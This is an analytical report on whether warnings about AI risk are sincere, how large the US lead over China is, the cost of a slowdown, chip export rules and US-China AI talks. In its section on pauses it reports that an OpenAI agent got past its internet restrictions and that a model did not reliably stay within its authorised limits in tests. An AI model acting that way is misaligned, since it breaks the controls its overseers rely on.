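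Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, according to CNBC reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, by a journalist critical of the industry, reports that a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. It also reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

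Tyler Johnston, who made that discovery for the Midas Project, thinks industry insiders are promoting much of the backlash against safety researchers. But in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded too, and that any powerful interest group deserves suspicion. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports safety rules, as Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports.

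| Money | Amount | Main use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations on existential risk from AI | $1.1–1.5 billion, by Weiss-Blatt's estimate | Research, policy work and publicity | *Test Information Space* |
| Coefficient's grant to Redwood | $36.6 million | Research on controlling AI | TNW |
| Amodei's gift to Public First | $1 million | Election campaigns | Transformer |
| Pro-AI super PAC, 2025 | Over $100 million | Election campaigns | Center for AI Safety |
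| Build American AI | $10 million | Campaign for a national AI policy | Pixel Envy |

The rows do not add up to a total for either side. Amodei's gift is a single donation, and the first row covers many years. For comparison, Coefficient Giving puts philanthropic spending on climate change at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023 alone.

### An election and two stock-market listings

Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the "psyop" on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's warning. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*, a French article, sets out Sacks's evidence:

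- The Wall Street Journal published an article about Coxon within hours of his post. An acquaintance of Sacks claimed to have seen it 18 minutes before the post, but the newspaper has since updated the page, so nobody can check.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.
- The first people to share the post included Tallinn, who was an early investor in Anthropic, and staff of groups that favour regulation.
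- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon less than two hours later.

If the acquaintance was right, somebody had probably briefed a reporter in advance, which is common when people plan to make news. The rest could also be expected if people who had worried about AI for years saw a message they agreed with. Confirming the charge would take messages or payments connecting Coxon, or those who spread his post, to a political campaign, and Sacks's list includes none.

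Sacks made a more moderate claim to CBS News, that "there is an incentive for political actors to try and amplify the fear" during an election season (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). That is plausible. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an agency that could block AI releases or order a pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). But the same article reports that before the election, senior Republicans were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models. The election also cannot explain Clark's essay, published almost 13 months before the vote.

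The commercial timing of the warnings deserves at least as much suspicion. According to L'ADN, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and OpenAI was expected to follow. Some investors could take a warning that a product could kill everyone as a sign that it will be extraordinarily powerful, although the same warning could deter others. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), written by critics of the industry, argues that fears of existential risk have done as much as anything to speed up AI development.

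### What the warnings have cost

A pause or a resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because it usually means giving something up. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It paused more work in September, after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

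The shelved release was probably the most expensive of these decisions, since OpenAI could not sell the model. But most of the pauses were short, and they followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies and exposed them to lawsuits. Those are reasons to pause whether or not executives expect a catastrophe. The pauses are good evidence that the companies consider some current models hard to control, but weak evidence that their executives expect human extinction.

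Coxon's departure is more convincing evidence, at least about his own motives. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, with a stock-market listing approaching, so he may have given up a great deal of money. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing existential risk in public, which makes little sense if the warnings are marketing. But Hubinger and Clark have spoken openly while working at Anthropic, so the discouragement is not a complete ban.

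The employees who signed the July letter also had money at stake. Pirate Wires (2026), which is critical of effective altruism, notes that the planned stock market listings would make many of them very rich. If a slowdown lowered the share price, they would lose money, although most would presumably still be wealthy.

However, the companies that give these warnings keep building AI. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks said it "doesn't make sense" to him that Amodei is running a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI will end humanity. The journalist Derek Thompson similarly asked Clark why private companies should build something that Anthropic has compared to nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI was more like a factory producing cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society had to decide how to govern such factories. His answer explains why he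 would not simply ban AI, but not why Anthropic should be one of the companies building it.

Amodei says Anthropic keeps building AI because less careful companies would otherwise take the lead. Someone who sincerely believed this would keep building, but so would someone who only wanted the money, so continuing to build is poor evidence of either motive. The warnings had not obviously hurt sales by October 2025, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months.

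### When a motive matters

A roofer who says a roof leaks stands to gain from the repair, but the roof may still leak. If a company would warn of disaster whether or not one was coming, its warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. As Adelstein said of the donors, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

The motive behind a warning matters less when outsiders can check the claim, and they can check some claims about AI but not others. Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems, and the British government has tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, so neither claim depends on trusting an AI company. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for how much of its research Claude leads, and Coxon's word for what executives say in private. There is more reason to discount these claims because of who makes them.

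Companies' reassurances call for the same caution, because a company that might exaggerate distant dangers to seem powerful also has a reason to hide current faults that would put off customers. Amodei told CBS News that the industry had lied to people about the risks.

### The officials' own interests

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and his career gives him reasons to dislike regulation. His investments have included Facebook and SpaceX, according to a company biography cited by CBS News, though this does not show what he owns now. Fortune (2025) reported that his firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House. Selling those stakes removes two direct conflicts of interest, but a technology investor may still profit from cheap, lightly regulated AI through other companies.

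Sacks's allies have similar interests. He made the case about regulatory capture in November 2025 on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z's *David Sacks* (2025)). The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, now sits with Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks's podcast co-host David Friedberg on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has also endorsed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. Trump himself has owned shares in AI companies.

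Regulatory capture can produce weaker rules as well as stricter ones. After Sacks and industry leaders objected to the draft of the June order, Trump cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30. That looks at least as much like capture as Anthropic's support for SB 53, which added a duty for Anthropic itself. White House spokesperson Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead. Officials do need to hear from people who understand the industry.

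Sacks's financial interests don't make him wrong, and his 2025 prediction that no company would pull far ahead has largely held. His interests matter more for claims that nobody else can check, such as the one about his acquaintance's 18 minutes. They will also matter for the study of AI risk he is leading for the administration's task force. If the council publishes its evidence, readers can judge the study without trusting him.

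## Would caution cost the United States its lead over China?

Even if the warnings about AI are sincere and largely correct, slowing down could be a mistake if China used the time to overtake the United States. This is the administration's main argument against a pause. Officials seldom set it out in full, but it has four premises:

1. The United States leads China by about a year.
2. China will not stop.
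3. The country that leads in AI will have decisive military and economic power.
4. A pause would therefore be more dangerous than the risk it addresses.

Trump gave the one-year figure in the same conversation in which he said he had no concerns about extinction. Business Standard quotes him as adding that a year is "considered a lot". David Sacks signed the 2025 Action Plan, which describes a "race to achieve global dominance". On 30 September 2026, days before he became head of the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton rejected a pause. He told CNBC that "super intelligence is a national security issue" and that it would be unwise to back away while other countries developed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

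Scott Bessent is one of the officials most worried about hacking, but in June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

### How big is the lead?

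Trump did not say how he arrived at a year. Published estimates run from almost no lead to 14 months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).

| Estimate | What it compares | Size of the gap | Period |
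|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Not stated | About 12 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, by country | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to about the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed | Best closed models and best open ones | 4 months, or 8 index points, on average | Since January 2026 |
| Stanford, as reported by Business Today | Scores of the top models | 2.7% | March 2026 |

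Epoch AI and Stanford even disagree about who has been ahead. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Stanford found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February of that year. Both can be right, because a model can top one set of tests and not another. Stanford's 2.7% gap is a difference in scores, which is hard to convert into time because two models can score nearly the same on easy tests and still be many months apart on harder work.

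Index points are only slightly easier to convert into months. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). But the average lag it measured directly was four months. Such mismatches arise partly because companies release models in jumps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the trailing model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line.

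Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. That was higher than GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. An analyst could defend any lag between five and eight months, depending on which of the two they used for comparison.

Comparing open and closed models is close to comparing China with the United States, since the best open models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese. But China also has closed models, and American companies have kept some of their strongest models, such as Mythos Preview, from the public. Rankings of public models may therefore understate the American lead in models already built.

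In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking capability was doubling every 4.7 months. If Chinese models followed the same path, a 12-month American lead would mean nearly six times the capability (2 to the power of 12/4.7), while a four-month lead would mean less than twice. But the gap can disappear on a particular task. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 at spotting software flaws.

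Trump's figure of a one-year lead is possible but near the top of the range. A lead of about four to eight months fits the public data better, although most of these data predate the summer of 2026 and may not reflect any gap that GPT-6 Astra opened in September.

### Would China stop?

Trump's unsourced claim that China would do nothing to hold AI back conflicts with what President Xi Jinping reportedly told him in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate against AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control".

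This is not an offer to stop, and such statements are easy to make. China would probably carry on if the United States paused alone. But "Pacing the Frontier," which the employees signed, called for countries to be able to slow down together, the Los Angeles Times noted. It is much less clear that China would refuse a joint slowdown, since it is behind and would lose no ground to the United States. The Chinese government also puts great weight on political control, which gives it reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control.

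### What a lead of a few months is worth

Trump told reporters on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). A lead of a few months would be decisive only if something made it grow. A runaway cycle of self-improvement could do that, but Sacks has argued that no such cycle is under way.

If Sacks is right, the follower catches up within months, and the advantage depends more on how well companies and armed forces use AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that kind of adoption to take decades. The race matters most if Sacks is wrong, because a small lead could then become permanent. But safety researchers also fear that scenario most, because the leader would be the first to build a system that might escape control and would have the least time to test it.

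Which country leads also depends on the measure. According to Caixin Global (2026), the AI Index shows the United States with more of the leading models (50 to China's 30) and $285.9 billion in private investment, while China is ahead in publications and robots.

A lead of a few months plainly helps in defending against hacking. Bessent said in November that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. If American defenders get a new capability first, they can repair their software before attackers have that capability. But they have to do so quickly, since a bank that takes eight months to install a fix gains little from a four-month lead.

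Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, describes a less final contest with China than Trump and Bessent do. He said in December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, not the "strangulation" of China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Countries that expect to maintain a balance of power do not usually expect one invention to decide the contest.

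### A six-month slowdown, worked through

How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead and on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American advances. If they copy a lot, slower American progress eventually slows them too.

Suppose that American developers end up six months behind where they would otherwise have been, while China does not slow down on purpose. If c is the share of China's progress that comes from copying, China gains 6 × (1 − c) months. Once the slowdown has had its full effect, the leads would be as follows.

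| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | A 12-month lead becomes | A 4-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | China leads by 2 months |
| Half | 9 months | 1 month |
| All | 12 months | 4 months |

With the 12-month lead Trump claims, the United States stays ahead in every row of the table. With a four-month lead, it stays ahead only if more than a third of China's progress comes from copying. So the official most confident about the lead has the least reason to fear a short slowdown.

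The bottom row doesn't show a temporary loss of the American lead. During a complete halt, Chinese developers would keep catching up by learning from the last few months of American models. A developer that only copied and started four months behind would catch up after four months, then have nothing new to copy until the Americans resumed. The Americans would then need another four months to restore their lead.

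Nobody knows how much of China's AI progress comes from copying American work. American models have long been first on Epoch AI's index, which could be because Chinese developers copy them or because China has fewer advanced chips. DeepSeek-R1's brief tie with the top American model in Stanford's comparison suggests that Chinese developers can do more than copy. The share that comes from copying may also change, because a developer that catches up has to start inventing.

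A longer slowdown is more likely to lose the lead. Dario Amodei would like an extra year or two to study current models. If half of any American delay also slowed China, because China copies American models, one extra year would shrink the lead by six months. That would put the United States behind if it had started four months ahead. Without some arrangement with China, the United States could follow his proposal and stay ahead only if it had a large lead or if China's progress depended heavily on copying.

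The race with China is a good argument against a long American pause, but many of the researchers' other proposals would slow development much less. A test before release delays sales of a finished model, but the company can keep working on the next one. Incident reports and evaluators inside companies hardly slow development at all. The race is therefore a poor argument against using these measures to find out what the models do.

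The last premise, that a pause is more dangerous than the risk it is meant to reduce, also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a slowdown cut the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raised the chance of China taking the lead by 20 points. The slowdown would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than 20 times as bad as China taking the lead. Most people would probably say that human extinction meets that threshold but a large cyberattack doesn't.

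### Spending the lead, and checking the rival

The researchers' most basic reply is that nobody wins a race to build a system that can't be controlled. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS made a version of this point about the Action Plan in 2025. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave it some support in an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

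This reply persuades only people who share the researchers' fear of losing control of such a system. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will see building it as an advantage rather than a danger. It may also think that if somebody is going to build one, its own companies would be more careful than China's.

A second reply is that a lead is valuable because a country can give up some of it to make AI safer. One difficulty is that companies decide how fast to develop AI, and their closest competitors are mostly one another. If OpenAI alone slowed down to work on safety, it would lose ground to Anthropic and Google as well as to China. The companies would have to slow down together, which would require a law or the antitrust protection that JD Vance opposes.

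The third reply is that the two countries could agree to slow down and check that the other was doing so. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from few suppliers and sit in large buildings that use a lot of power. Onni Aarne of IAPS has studied ways to check where such chips are. The US government already expects exporters to keep track of chips after a sale. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a November 2026 rule says exporters should keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them.

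But inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. They would have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work for customers, probably without seeing the company's secrets. Better software could also let a country make progress with fewer chips than the inspectors' limit. Washington can threaten to cut off a data centre in Malaysia that keeps poor records, but it has much less leverage over a Chinese military laboratory.

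Trust is even harder to establish, because the more a government expects to gain from winning, the more it is tempted to cheat. If both governments believe that the winner takes everything, each will suspect the other of running a secret programme and be tempted to start one. Armed forces also have reasons to hurry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. In September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

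Less ambitious agreements need less trust. A country that warns its rival about an escaped AI agent gives up little if the agent threatens both. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that talks would help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, a benefit that does not depend on trust.

### What the two governments have done

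The administration has been talking to China about AI safety while Trump attacks the idea of international rules. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow. American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

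When Xi visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for their countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

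Trump was less enthusiastic, saying at the time of the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. About a week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Bessent kept the talks going. On 10 November he said that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance them, and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The administration will not require such tests at home, though.

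The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not yet decided which military actions count as "major" or explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

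Trump sent mixed signals on that trip. He told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He may be open to a deal with Xi but opposed to rules written by an international body.

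Whether the dialogue met its November deadline depends on whether the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen counts as a meeting. By early December there was no public report of officials or technical experts meeting separately to compare tests or try out the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, for the fourth time that year.

### Do chip exports fit the argument?

The administration allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, if they have a licence. A government that believed a narrow lead over China would decide the future would presumably refuse to sell China the chips that could close that lead. Bessent called Trump's position a "very firm line" and said that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve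 humans, Bessent says*.

There is a respectable case for selling American chips to China. If Chinese developers depend on them, they have less reason to invest in Chinese chips, and Washington can cut off the supply later. But the sales create little dependence unless Chinese developers order many chips, and many orders would help China train better models. Either outcome is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing matters more than staying ahead.

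On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so 750 would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which Biden's order required companies to report a model. Chinese companies can therefore still rent chips for small projects, but not for a frontier-scale training run.

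The rule on remote access to advanced AI chips fits the race argument well, though it came 22 months into Trump's term. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Commerce Department to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sees this as a sign of a split between agencies. It also notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law. If a court agrees with the earlier advice, the remote-access gap could reopen.

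Chip controls also weaken the case against caution. They slow China without speeding up American AI, so every month they add to the lead is a month American companies could spend on testing. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, and if chips matter as much as the export rules imply, the United States has more room for caution than he suggests when he talks about the race.
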